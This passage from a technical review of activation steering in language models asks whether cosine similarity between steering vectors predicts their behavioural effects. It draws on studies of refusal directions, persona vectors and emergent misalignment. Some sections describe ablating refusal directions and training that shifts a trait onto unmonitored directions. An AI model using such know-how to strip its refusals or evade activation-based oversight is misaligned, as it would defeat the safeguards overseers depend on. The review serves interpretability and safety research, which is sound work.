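| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | -0.13 | -0.39 to 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | -0.11 | -0.39 to 0.19 |

All three correlations are slightly negative, but the precaution depends on a positive one. The intervals rule out a correlation above 0.19, so the cosine can't have been a good warning across these vectors. They don't show that the correlation is exactly zero, and none of the models passed an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.2.

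The test has limits that could explain why other researchers reach different conclusions. Only 16 of the 96 prompts were borderline-harmful requests, but the effect on refusal was averaged over all 96. If steering changed refusal only on those 16, the average change would be a sixth as large as the change on those prompts, and harder to distinguish from noise. The borderline prompts also include harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, and the test didn't cover deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A study of clearly harmful requests could find a different relationship.

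The choice of refusal vector may also matter. The number of vectors in the table suggests that the authors used their own vector for strict refusal, built from prompts that express or suppress that behaviour, rather than a refusal direction like that of Arditi and colleagues. These two vectors could have quite different cosines with a third. A correlation over ordinary behaviours is also weak evidence about a vector nearly parallel to the refusal direction, since intervening on it would be almost the same as intervening on the refusal direction itself.

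How steering affects safety behaviour also seems to differ between models. In Qwen, the elaboration pattern accounts for 60% of the squared size of significant effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with 41% and 43% in the two Gemma models. A vector in Qwen may therefore change refusal mainly by making replies more or less elaborate, whatever its cosine with the refusal direction, so a low cosine is not evidence that the vector does not affect refusal. A more reliable check is to steer at the intended strength and count refusals, both on requests the model should decline and on similar ones it should answer.

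## Where geometric agreement does predict behaviour

The previous section showed that the cosine between the steering vectors for two behaviours only weakly predicts cross-effects. Geometric measures have better predicted narrower outcomes, such as whether a steering vector will work reliably, or whether a direction from one fine-tuned model will also work in another. These studies compare several kinds of vector, and some don't compare two steering vectors at all.

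### Agreement among the training pairs

In a dataset of paired examples, the mean difference is the average of the differences within the pairs. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether agreement among these pair differences predicts how well their average steers the model. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions, with each dataset covering one behaviour. One dataset, for example, has the model choose between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. For each question, they recorded the layer-13 activation with one answer filled in, then with the other, and subtracted. They averaged these differences over 250 questions to get the steering vector.

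Directional agreement is the average cosine between a dataset's pair differences and the steering vector, which is the mean of those differences. If the differences are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their mean is (3.5, 3.5), and each has a cosine of 0.99 with it. If they are (3, 4) and (3, -4), the mean is (3, 0) and each cosine is only 0.6.

Braun and colleagues then steered the model on 500 new questions per dataset and measured how much the gap between its scores for the two answers changed. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which the gap moved the wrong way. Across all datasets, the gap moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset.

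*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same experiments, reports that directional agreement has statistically significant Spearman correlations with the average effect, the share of questions moved the wrong way, and a ranking of the datasets by how steeply the effect rises with the dose. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance at the 5% level, so significance alone doesn't show that the prediction is strong.

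The thesis's data on vector lengths show more clearly how much the datasets differ. The components of the pair differences along the steering vector s average exactly ‖s‖, so if every pair difference has length L, directional agreement is ‖s‖/L. L is about twice ‖s‖ in the datasets that steer best, which gives an agreement of about 0.5, and more than four times ‖s‖ in those that steer worst, which gives an agreement below 0.25.

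The same formula suggests that the length of the steering vectors explains part of the result. Braun and colleagues added each vector at its full length. When pair differences disagree, they partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. The vectors from incoherent datasets therefore gave a smaller push, which would reduce their average effect even if their directions were equally good. The share of questions moved the wrong way is better evidence, because lengthening a small push changes the size of its effect but not the sign.

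In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Bas and Novak compared the length of the steering vector, which is the mean of the pair differences, with the quality of steering for 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship. A vector can be short because the pair differences disagree or because they agree but are all small, so its length is not a substitute for measuring their agreement.

Directional agreement measures how coherent one direction is. It compares each pair difference with an average that includes it, and gives one number per dataset. It can't show whether a vector for another behaviour, or a second vector for the same behaviour, would have the same effect.

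Directional agreement also predicts steering reliability only between datasets that use the same prompt format. In one experiment in the thesis, every positive example included an instruction to show the behaviour, and every negative example included an instruction to avoid it. The pair differences then agreed much more. When the answer was not filled in, a vector from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. But steering did not become more reliable, and vectors from every format still moved 29% to 43% of questions the wrong way on average. Agreement probably rose because each pair difference now contained the same component from the wording of the instructions. All the tests used the original format, which may have favoured its own vectors, but higher directional agreement is still not a good reason to choose a prompt format.

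### Movement along a trait direction during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can change a model's character in ways that aren't described in the dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a persona vector as the difference between a model's activations when it is instructed to be evil, for example, and when it is instructed to be kind. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on narrow data shifts activations along these vectors, and that the shifts can account for the harmful behaviour that follows.

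If a and b are a model's average activations on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, the shift along a unit persona vector v is (b - a)·v. Unlike a cosine, this projection also depends on how far the activations moved.

Persona vectors seem to last through training, which is one reason to trust a vector from the original model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors at successive stages of a model's initial training. Vectors from early stages still steered four traits in the finished chat model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. By contrast, the effects of features in Claude Mythos Preview often changed over post-training. The two findings concern different models and different kinds of direction, so we cannot assume that either holds elsewhere.

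A shift that accompanies a behaviour may not cause it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests a similar idea causally. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having it read the same text after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations throughout training. The rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

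The intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning was much less effective, eliminating 36% of the harmful answers (95% interval 17% to 52%). The finished model's behaviour may therefore also depend on other directions, whose contribution a shift along the persona directions alone would not include.

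A small shift is also poor evidence that a model is safe if the training was designed to keep the shift small. Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues penalised movement along a trait direction during fine-tuning, and that the model came to represent the trait along other directions. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised the rate of harmful answers from 24% to 51%, though with only one training run per condition.

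### One misalignment direction in several models

Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues ask whether models fine-tuned on different data become misaligned along the same direction. Each model's direction is the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Li and colleagues report that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8.

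Soligo and colleagues also tested this similarity by intervention and found that a direction from one fine-tuned model suppressed misalignment in others. This is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities because it directly shows that one model's direction can replace another's.

Nadaf used a different comparison and found that three fine-tunes of one model, on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, had shifted its activations in similar directions. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of directional similarity, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes of matched size. Those weight changes are a much stricter baseline than random directions, which have an expected score of 0.014.

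However, the effects were unequal despite the shared direction. Training on financial advice raised the log-probability of misaligned answers to medical questions, relative to aligned ones, by 51 units, while training on medical advice raised it by only 11 for financial questions.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the parts of the network that produce the shared direction. They used three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same kinds of advice. They ranked each model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, by how far copying a head's output into the original model moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original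 model.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, no replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one model to another affected the target model's preference between fixed answers 59% to 119% as much as its own heads did. These results support the convergence claim, but they come from nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from the same answers, written by the medical model, which probably makes the directions, and so the rankings of the heads, more alike than if each model had supplied its own answers.

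#### Where the convergence fails

Li and colleagues found that convergence depends on the format of the training data. They compared misalignment directions from fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, including some trained on data they had rewritten as code, such as bad medical advice turned into functions that return the same advice. The "unpopular taste" data express unusual aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

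| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | -0.04 | -0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular taste | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and medical advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
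| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular taste as code | -0.12 | -0.31 to -0.06 |

In Qwen, the direction for medical advice is more similar to the direction for opinions about music than to the one for the same medical advice written as code. The code versions also caused less misalignment, which could make their directions noisier and lower the cosines. But noise pulls a cosine towards zero, so it can't easily explain the negative cosines.

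They also tested a transfer between two of the Olmo models. The model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The cosine of -0.04 between the two directions correctly indicated that one could not replace the other, but it did not predict that the rate of misaligned answers would more than triple. This result comes from a single pair of models and doesn't contradict the successful transfers between models trained on similar kinds of advice.

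Emergent misalignment is also less general than the early papers suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models and found it consistently in only two. A shared misalignment direction can matter only in models that become misaligned.

#### Similarity to the training data

Li and colleagues had more success predicting which prompts would produce harmful answers. For each of 822 prompts, they took the activation in the original model and computed its cosine with the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance (1 minus the cosine) and harmfulness averaged -0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with -0.07 for the original models.

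This cosine compares activations with each other, not with a steering vector. The correlation also makes the method look better than it is, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances and used the layer with the best result. In three of the four training datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

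Distance stopped working when they changed only the wording of a question. They paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to the end, and used three measures to predict the changes in harmfulness. These are the correlations for the different measures:

| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance from training data | Projection on misalignment direction | Projection on fitted direction |
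|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Added tokens | -0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical | Paraphrase | -0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | -0.10 | -0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | -0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | -0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

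A distance measure that predicted behaviour well would have strongly negative correlations. The misalignment direction, an ordinary mean difference, gives results that range from useless to good. Li and colleagues trained the fitted direction on the harmfulness scores of other prompts, and it did better in every row. As with the refitted probes in the previous section, the improvement required data on the behaviour itself.

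### Using a cosine to choose a direction for ablation

A mean difference can include a lot of variation unrelated to its concept, such as sentence length. Ablating it may then remove mostly that variation and leave the behaviour intact. In a small study posted on a discussion forum, an independent researcher tested a warning sign for this problem, covering refusal and sycophancy in four model families. The researcher computed the mean difference twice, once as usual and once after removing the axis along which activations vary most within the classes, and called the second version whitened, although full whitening would rescale every axis.

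If the cosine between the plain mean difference and its whitened version is at least 0.80, the method ablates the plain version. Otherwise it ablates the whitened one. For refusal in Gemma-2, the cosine was 0.54. Ablating the plain version raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while ablating the whitened version lowered it by 17. For refusal in Llama-3, the cosine was at least 0.92 and the plain version worked.

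The researcher fitted the 0.80 threshold to the same data. No observed cosine fell between 0.55 and 0.92, so any threshold in that range would have led to the same choices in all 22 cases. New cases could fall in that range, and there is no evidence yet about where the boundary should be.

The study reports that the method found a working direction in all 17 cases where one existed and raised an alarm in the other five. But the alarm comes from the method's ablation test, and the cosine is used only to choose which version to test. With only two versions, a researcher could ablate both and compare the results, which would make the cosine unnecessary.

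### Does similarity work best within one concept, model and layer?

The successful comparisons mostly involve vectors that act through the same later layers, or through layers that fine-tuning has changed only a little, so the effect gradient is similar for both vectors. If the vectors also differ mainly by noise, the average-case argument applies, and a high cosine implies a similar effect. This suggests that similarity is most informative when both vectors estimate the same concept at the same layer of the same model.

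Luo and colleagues found a strong correlation for one behaviour at one layer, and Sadeghi and Becker made accurate predictions for vectors derived from one mean difference. Both results fit this suggestion.

Soligo and colleagues' directions also worked across models that had been fine-tuned separately, so the comparison need not be limited to one model. Fine-tunes of the same original model start with the same weights, so their activation spaces probably remain comparable. Models trained from scratch don't share starting weights, and their directions need translating before they can be used in another model.

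The condition that both vectors represent "one concept" is too loose. Researchers use "misalignment" for the effects of both medical advice and insecure code, but the directions for the two are nearly orthogonal in Olmo. Matching the format of the data seems to matter at least as much as matching the name of the concept. At least one of the vectors must also be known to change behaviour, since two similar vectors can both be ineffective, as Nguyen and colleagues' hint vectors were in Qwen-3.5 9B.

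A low cosine between two vectors for the same concept is not good evidence that they aren't interchangeable, even though a high cosine is evidence that they are. In the thesis, different prompt formats produced vectors for the same behaviour with cosines as low as 0.07, but the vectors had similar average effects.

Luo and colleagues' result may also exaggerate the advantage of staying within one concept, because their cosines cover a wide range, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A fair test would build many vectors for each of several concepts, use the same model, layer and dose, and compare pairs within a concept to pairs between concepts that have equal cosines. If the pairs within a concept still had more similar effects, that would be much stronger evidence for the advantage.

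## Dissimilar directions that act alike, and orthogonal ones that interfere

Two orthogonal vectors can produce nearly the same output, and removing one of two orthogonal directions can weaken the other a few layers later. A low cosine between two directions therefore doesn't guarantee that they have different effects, or that intervening on one will leave the other unchanged.

### Hundreds of orthogonal vectors for writing code

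*I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, July 2024) is an early example. It used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model whose activations have 2,048 entries. Jacob G-W started with a vector that made the model answer in Python code when added at layer 8, then searched for a second vector, orthogonal to the first, that produced nearly the same activations at layer 16. The next search was for a third vector orthogonal to both, and so on. The search used a single prompt, but the vectors also worked on other prompts. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python, before the results got worse.

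By the 1/a² count from an earlier section, 800 orthogonal vectors can have equal first-order effects only if each has a cosine of at most 0.035 with the effect gradient. Vectors with such small cosines must be long to have much effect. The original vector had length 7, and the later ones had length about 20. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has the same component along the gradient as a vector of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1, so the lengths fit this explanation.

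If the response were linear, the average of the first 20 vectors would work about as well as each one alone, because averaging preserves their shared component along the gradient. Instead, the model no longer wrote code when the average was used. A reader of the post pointed out that the average of 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 is only about 4.5 long, and that even the individual vectors had no effect when shortened to 7. When the author rescaled the averages to roughly the original length, the model wrote code again. The effect therefore depended on the total length of the added vector as well as its component along any one direction, so a first-order explanation is at best incomplete.

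Another reader objected that the result is unsurprising, because nonlinear layers can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly parallel outputs and the search looked for inputs that do this. The experiment shows that such vectors exist, but not that the model uses 800 directions to represent code. The vectors may be unusual inputs that no ordinary prompt produces, which the author also considered possible.

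Not every behaviour has so many orthogonal steering vectors that produce it. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to improve a model's mathematical reasoning. At each of two layers, they then trained two more vectors, constrained to be orthogonal to the original and to each other, and each new vector gave lower accuracy than the one before. This task is harder than the 2024 one because a vector has to help with many different problems instead of reproducing the activations on one prompt.

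Wollschläger and colleagues found up to five orthogonal directions for refusal in every model they tested, and mixtures of these directions with non-negative weights also affected refusal. They call the set of such mixtures a concept cone. The code vectors lost their effect when averaged, but Wollschläger and colleagues tested mixtures during training and scaled each one to length 1. More of the mixtures failed as the number of directions grew, especially in smaller models.

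### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

If many vectors have the same effect, we can't tell from that effect which of them, if any, matches the model's own representation. Venkatesh and Kurapath address this problem in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026). Shih, Winnicki and Darve cite that paper in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) for the point that interventions that produce the same behaviour need not identify a unique internal representation.

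The small-push formula gives one reason why dissimilar directions can act alike. Shafran and Geva found that the output barely responds to most directions, so adding a vector from this insensitive part of the space to a steering vector changes its direction but hardly changes its effect. By the earlier estimate, only about 2.5% of a typical mean difference's squared length is in the sensitive part, where the output does respond. If two unit vectors share exactly this component and are otherwise orthogonal, their cosine is 0.025, but to first order they change every next-token probability by the same amount.

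The two vectors may have different effects on another prompt, because the directions that affect the output change with the input. Testing more prompts therefore narrows down the vectors that could explain a behaviour, but it can't determine any part of a vector that doesn't affect the output on any of the tested prompts.

### A function vector and an edit to the model's own state

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a task with known rules to test whether a steering vector changes the model's internal state or just favours certain outputs. This is usually hard to tell because nobody knows what the correct internal state is. In their task, the model reads a sequence of moves and writes the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves.

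They located this bit in a 16-dimensional subspace, which they call a register, of the activation at layer 12. To flip the bit, they took the difference between the mean activations for its two values, kept only the part inside the register, and added it to the activation, leaving the text the model had already written unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the flipped state in 80% of held-out cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits in random subspaces. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match, so the model was computing from the edited bit rather than repeating an answer contained in the edit.

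Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a function vector, a steering vector that induces a task. It is the average output of selected attention heads over prompts in which the model does the task. Under the first set of rules, the function vector produced the target state in 64.3% of held-out cases. But its update had a median cosine of only 0.254 with the register edit, and 5.7% to 13.4% of the update's squared length was inside the register. They conclude that the function vector does not simply write to the register.

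That conclusion is reasonable, but the overlap may be more important than the cosine makes it look. A random vector would have only 0.4% of its squared length in 16 of the model's 3,584 dimensions. The function vector's update was also 2.19 times as long as the register edit, so with a cosine of 0.254, its component along the edit is about 0.254 × 2.19 = 0.56 times the edit's length. The update may therefore contain more than half of the register edit, plus a much larger push in other directions. Applying these two parts separately, as in the splitting test described earlier, would show which one is responsible. Shih and colleagues also leave open whether later layers turn the push in other directions into a change in the register.

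#### Steering without recreating the natural activation

A second experiment tested whether function vectors recreate the activation a model has when it performs a task normally. A Qwen model changed verbs from present to past tense, and a Llama model translated English into Spanish. Each of the 64 new queries per model appeared in a correct prompt with ten worked examples and in a shuffled prompt with the answers assigned to the wrong examples. All the interventions changed the last token's activation on the shuffled prompt.

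The table shows how much each intervention made the model favour the right answer. An effect of 1 equals the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer.

| Intervention at a single layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | -0.015 |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
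| Add the function vector at full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The function vectors worked only when they were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Copying the natural activation had almost no effect. So a vector can produce the right answer without recreating the natural activation at that layer. The experiment covers only one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The models may also represent the task at other layers or token positions.

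With pushes this long, direction mattered much less in Qwen than in Llama. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including the function vector for a different task, had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, higher than the intended vector's 0.54. A random vector had an effect of 0.18. In Llama, none of the four comparison vectors had an effect above 0.09. Testing only the intended vector in Qwen could have made a fairly general response to large pushes look specific to one direction.

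### Edits from different interpretability methods

Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions in which different methods change an activation to achieve the same result. The methods included steering vectors, probes, sparse autoencoders and two vocabulary-based lenses. The researchers used ten simple topics, such as coffee, yoga and snow, and counted an intervention as successful if the chosen word or phrase appeared in the model's text.

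The logit lens applies the model's final vocabulary matrix to an earlier activation, which gives a score for every token as if that layer were the last. The tuned lens adds a learned linear correction. To steer the model with either lens, the researchers raised the score of a word such as "yoga" above all others and converted the scores back into an activation. They then computed the cosine between each method's edits, where an edit is the edited activation minus the original.

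The two lenses produced very similar edits. Steering vectors and probes, which were derived from the same sentences, also produced edits very similar to each other. Edits from sparse autoencoders were somewhat similar to those from steering vectors and probes but nearly orthogonal to those from the lenses, even when all the methods succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the lenses find directions related to the next token, while the other methods find directions related to text the model has already read.

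Reconstruction error could also explain why edits with similar effects have low cosine similarity. A steering vector is added to the activation, but a sparse autoencoder or a lens rebuilds the whole activation from its features, and its errors become part of the edit. If two edits contain the same push of length 1, and each also contains an error of length 2, with the errors orthogonal to the push and to each other, the cosine between the edits is 1/5. Computing each edit by subtracting the method's reconstruction of the unedited activation, instead of the original activation, would remove most of this error.

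For the same size of edit, the lenses usually succeeded more often than the other methods, which needed larger edits. Two methods can also both make a model mention yoga but change the rest of the text differently. The comparison therefore shows that nearly orthogonal edits can achieve the same simple goal, but not that the edits are interchangeable.

### Comparing the changes at a later layer

Later layers can make orthogonal pushes nearly parallel. Suppose activations have two entries, and the next few layers replace the first entry with the sum of both and divide the second by ten. The pushes (1, 0) and (0, 1) then become (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.995. Later layers can also make similar pushes less similar. If they instead leave the first entry unchanged and multiply the second by ten, the pushes (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and their cosine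 falls from 0.995 to 0.71.

A researcher can detect such convergence in four steps:

1. Run the model on a fixed text without steering and record the activations at a later layer.
2. Run it on the same text with u added, and again with v added.
3. Subtract the unsteered activations from each set of steered ones to get the change caused by each vector.
4. Compute the cosine between the two changes at each token and average over many texts.

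A reader of the 2024 post did a simpler version of this with an unrelated prompt about feeding a cat. Adding different code vectors at layer 8 produced very similar activations at layer 16, whereas adding random vectors produced dissimilar ones.

Sinii and colleagues tested this more systematically. They trained a separate vector for each of the 28 layers (numbered from 0) of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to improve the model's answers to maths problems. Most vectors raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 14.3% without steering to between 35% and 40%.

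At intermediate layers, these vectors look unrelated. The change caused by the layer-10 vector has an average cosine of 0.51 with layer 11's own vector, but this falls to 0.18 by layer 16. But at the output of the final layer, the average changes caused by the vectors from layers 0 to 26 all have cosines of at least 0.75 with each other. The exception is the vector for layer 27, the last layer, which has a cosine of about 0.21 with the rest.

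The last vector also works differently, mainly by making the model start its answer with the word "To". Adding that word to the prompts, without any steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, or about three quarters of the vector's gain. So two vectors can both raise accuracy while having dissimilar effects on the final activation.

#### What the later comparison can miss

Similar changes at the final layer don't guarantee similar behaviour. The vectors for layers 23 and 24 raised accuracy by only 7 points, to about 21%, while the other vectors before the last layer raised it by 21 to 26 points. Yet the average changes these two vectors cause at the final layer also have cosines of at least 0.75 with those the other vectors cause. Sinii and colleagues traced the weak results to the normalisation at the start of layer 25, which limits the effect of these two vectors. Researchers should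 therefore report the lengths of the changes as well as their cosines.

The cosine of 0.75 also compares changes averaged over many tokens, which hides variation between tokens. The change at a single token has a cosine with the vector's average change of about 0.57 for the layer-0 vector and 0.70 for the layer-10 vector. If the remaining variation is unrelated between the two vectors, their changes at the same token could have a cosine of only about 0.3 (0.57 × 0.70 × 0.75). Computing the cosine at each token before averaging, as in the steps above, avoids this problem.

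A large change to the activation in almost any direction might also produce a similar effect later in the network, because the resulting activation is unlike any the model normally has. Random vectors of the same length are a suitable control for this.

#### What it costs

Comparing two vectors directly takes a single calculation, but comparing the changes they cause in later activations requires running the model with each vector. Comparing all 1,225 pairs of 50 vectors on 100 texts takes 5,000 steered runs and 100 unsteered ones, which is still less work than generating and rating replies. The text has to stay fixed, because once two interventions produce different words, their activations no longer correspond token by token. The comparison therefore misses effects that build up over a long reply.

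The larger drawback is that the comparison requires running the intervention first, so it no longer predicts the effect in advance. The closer the chosen layer is to the output, the more the comparison resembles measuring the effect itself. Ong and colleagues' propagation map estimates the later change from ordinary text, without steered runs, but its predictions were far from perfect.

### Orthogonal directions that weaken each other

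Wollschläger and colleagues used two refusal directions to test whether orthogonal directions are independent. The first, v, was the usual mean difference. They found the second, r, by optimising for an effect on refusal while keeping it exactly orthogonal to v. They then ablated one direction at every layer and tracked the other's expression, measured as its cosine with the activation at the prompt's last token.

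Removing r lowered the expression of v in later layers, and removing v lowered the expression of r. Both directions also affect refusal, even though their cosine is 0. A low cosine therefore doesn't guarantee that two directions have different effects or that they are independent.

A three-entry example shows how this can happen. Let r be the first axis and v the second, and let the activation be (1, 2, 10). Ablating v gives (1, 0, 10), which leaves the component along r at 1 because r and v are orthogonal. Suppose the next layer then adds the second entry to the first. Without ablation, the activation becomes (3, 2, 10), and its cosine with r is 0.28. With v ablated, it stays at (1, 0, 10), and the cosine is only 0.10. The difference arises because the layer's output along r depends on its input along v, and this dependence can't be determined from the angle between r and v.

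### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, called representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it, for a given set of activations and layers, if ablating either one leaves the other's expression unchanged at every layer. The test has three parts:

1. Run the model normally and record the cosine of the activation with λ and with μ at each layer.
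2. Run it again while ablating μ after every layer, and check that the cosines with λ are the same as before.
3. Do the same with the roles reversed, ablating λ and checking the cosines with μ.

To find directions that meet the criterion, they added a penalty to their optimisation equal to the squared difference between the normal and ablated cosines, averaged over layers and summed over both directions. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced a refusal direction that hardly affected the expression of the mean difference, and vice versa. So directions that don't interfere in this way can exist, but making them orthogonal is not enough to find them.

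The criterion covers only ablation, so half of the test passes automatically when an activation has no component along μ. In the toy example, ablating v from (1, 0, 10) changes nothing, but adding (0, 2, 0) makes the next layer triple the component along r. Two directions can therefore pass the test and still interfere when someone steers with one of them.

Using cosines also creates a small problem, because ablation shortens the activation and so raises its cosine with the directions that remain. In the toy example, removing v raises the cosine with r from 0.098 to 0.100, even though the component along r is still 1. When two orthogonal directions are both present in the activation, ablating one therefore always changes the cosine with the other at the first ablated layer. The change is small when each direction accounts for only a small part of the activation's length. Recording dot products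 alongside the cosines would separate this effect from real interference.

The training penalty applies only to the last token of harmful instructions, so the directions could still affect each other at earlier tokens or on other prompts. Averaging can also hide interference that raises the cosine on some prompts and lowers it on others.

Finally, representational independence measures how two directions affect each other, not how they combine to affect behaviour. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along each direction, and a later layer triggers a behaviour only if their sum is above 3. Removing either component stops the behaviour, and removing the other as well has no further effect. The effect of removing one component therefore depends on whether the other has been removed, even though neither direction changes how strongly the other is expressed. So representational independence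 is evidence that one direction does not feed into the other, but weaker evidence for Wollschläger and colleagues' claim that the directions belong to separate mechanisms.

### Making steering vectors orthogonal

One response to unwanted side effects is to make the steering vectors orthogonal before using them. Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried this with vectors for personality traits and found that the vectors still interfered with each other.

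The small-push formula explains why this can happen even without nonlinear effects. Suppose the vectors for traits A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting from B's vector its projection onto A's leaves (0, 0.8), which is orthogonal to A's vector. Pushing along (0, 0.8) can still change trait A, because the side effect depends on A's effect gradient rather than A's vector.

| Effect gradient for trait A | Effect of B's original vector on A | Effect after making it orthogonal |
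|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| (-1, 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The subtraction removes the side effect only if A's gradient points along A's steering vector. It removes less than half of the side effect in the second row, and makes the side effect four times as large in the third.

To remove the first-order effect on A, we would have to make B's vector orthogonal to A's gradient instead. With a gradient of (1, 1), this turns (0.6, 0.8) into (-0.1, 0.1). If B's own gradient is (0, 1), the vector's intended effect on B then falls from 0.8 to 0.1. A's gradient also varies between prompts, so a vector that has no first-order effect on A on one prompt may still have one on the next.
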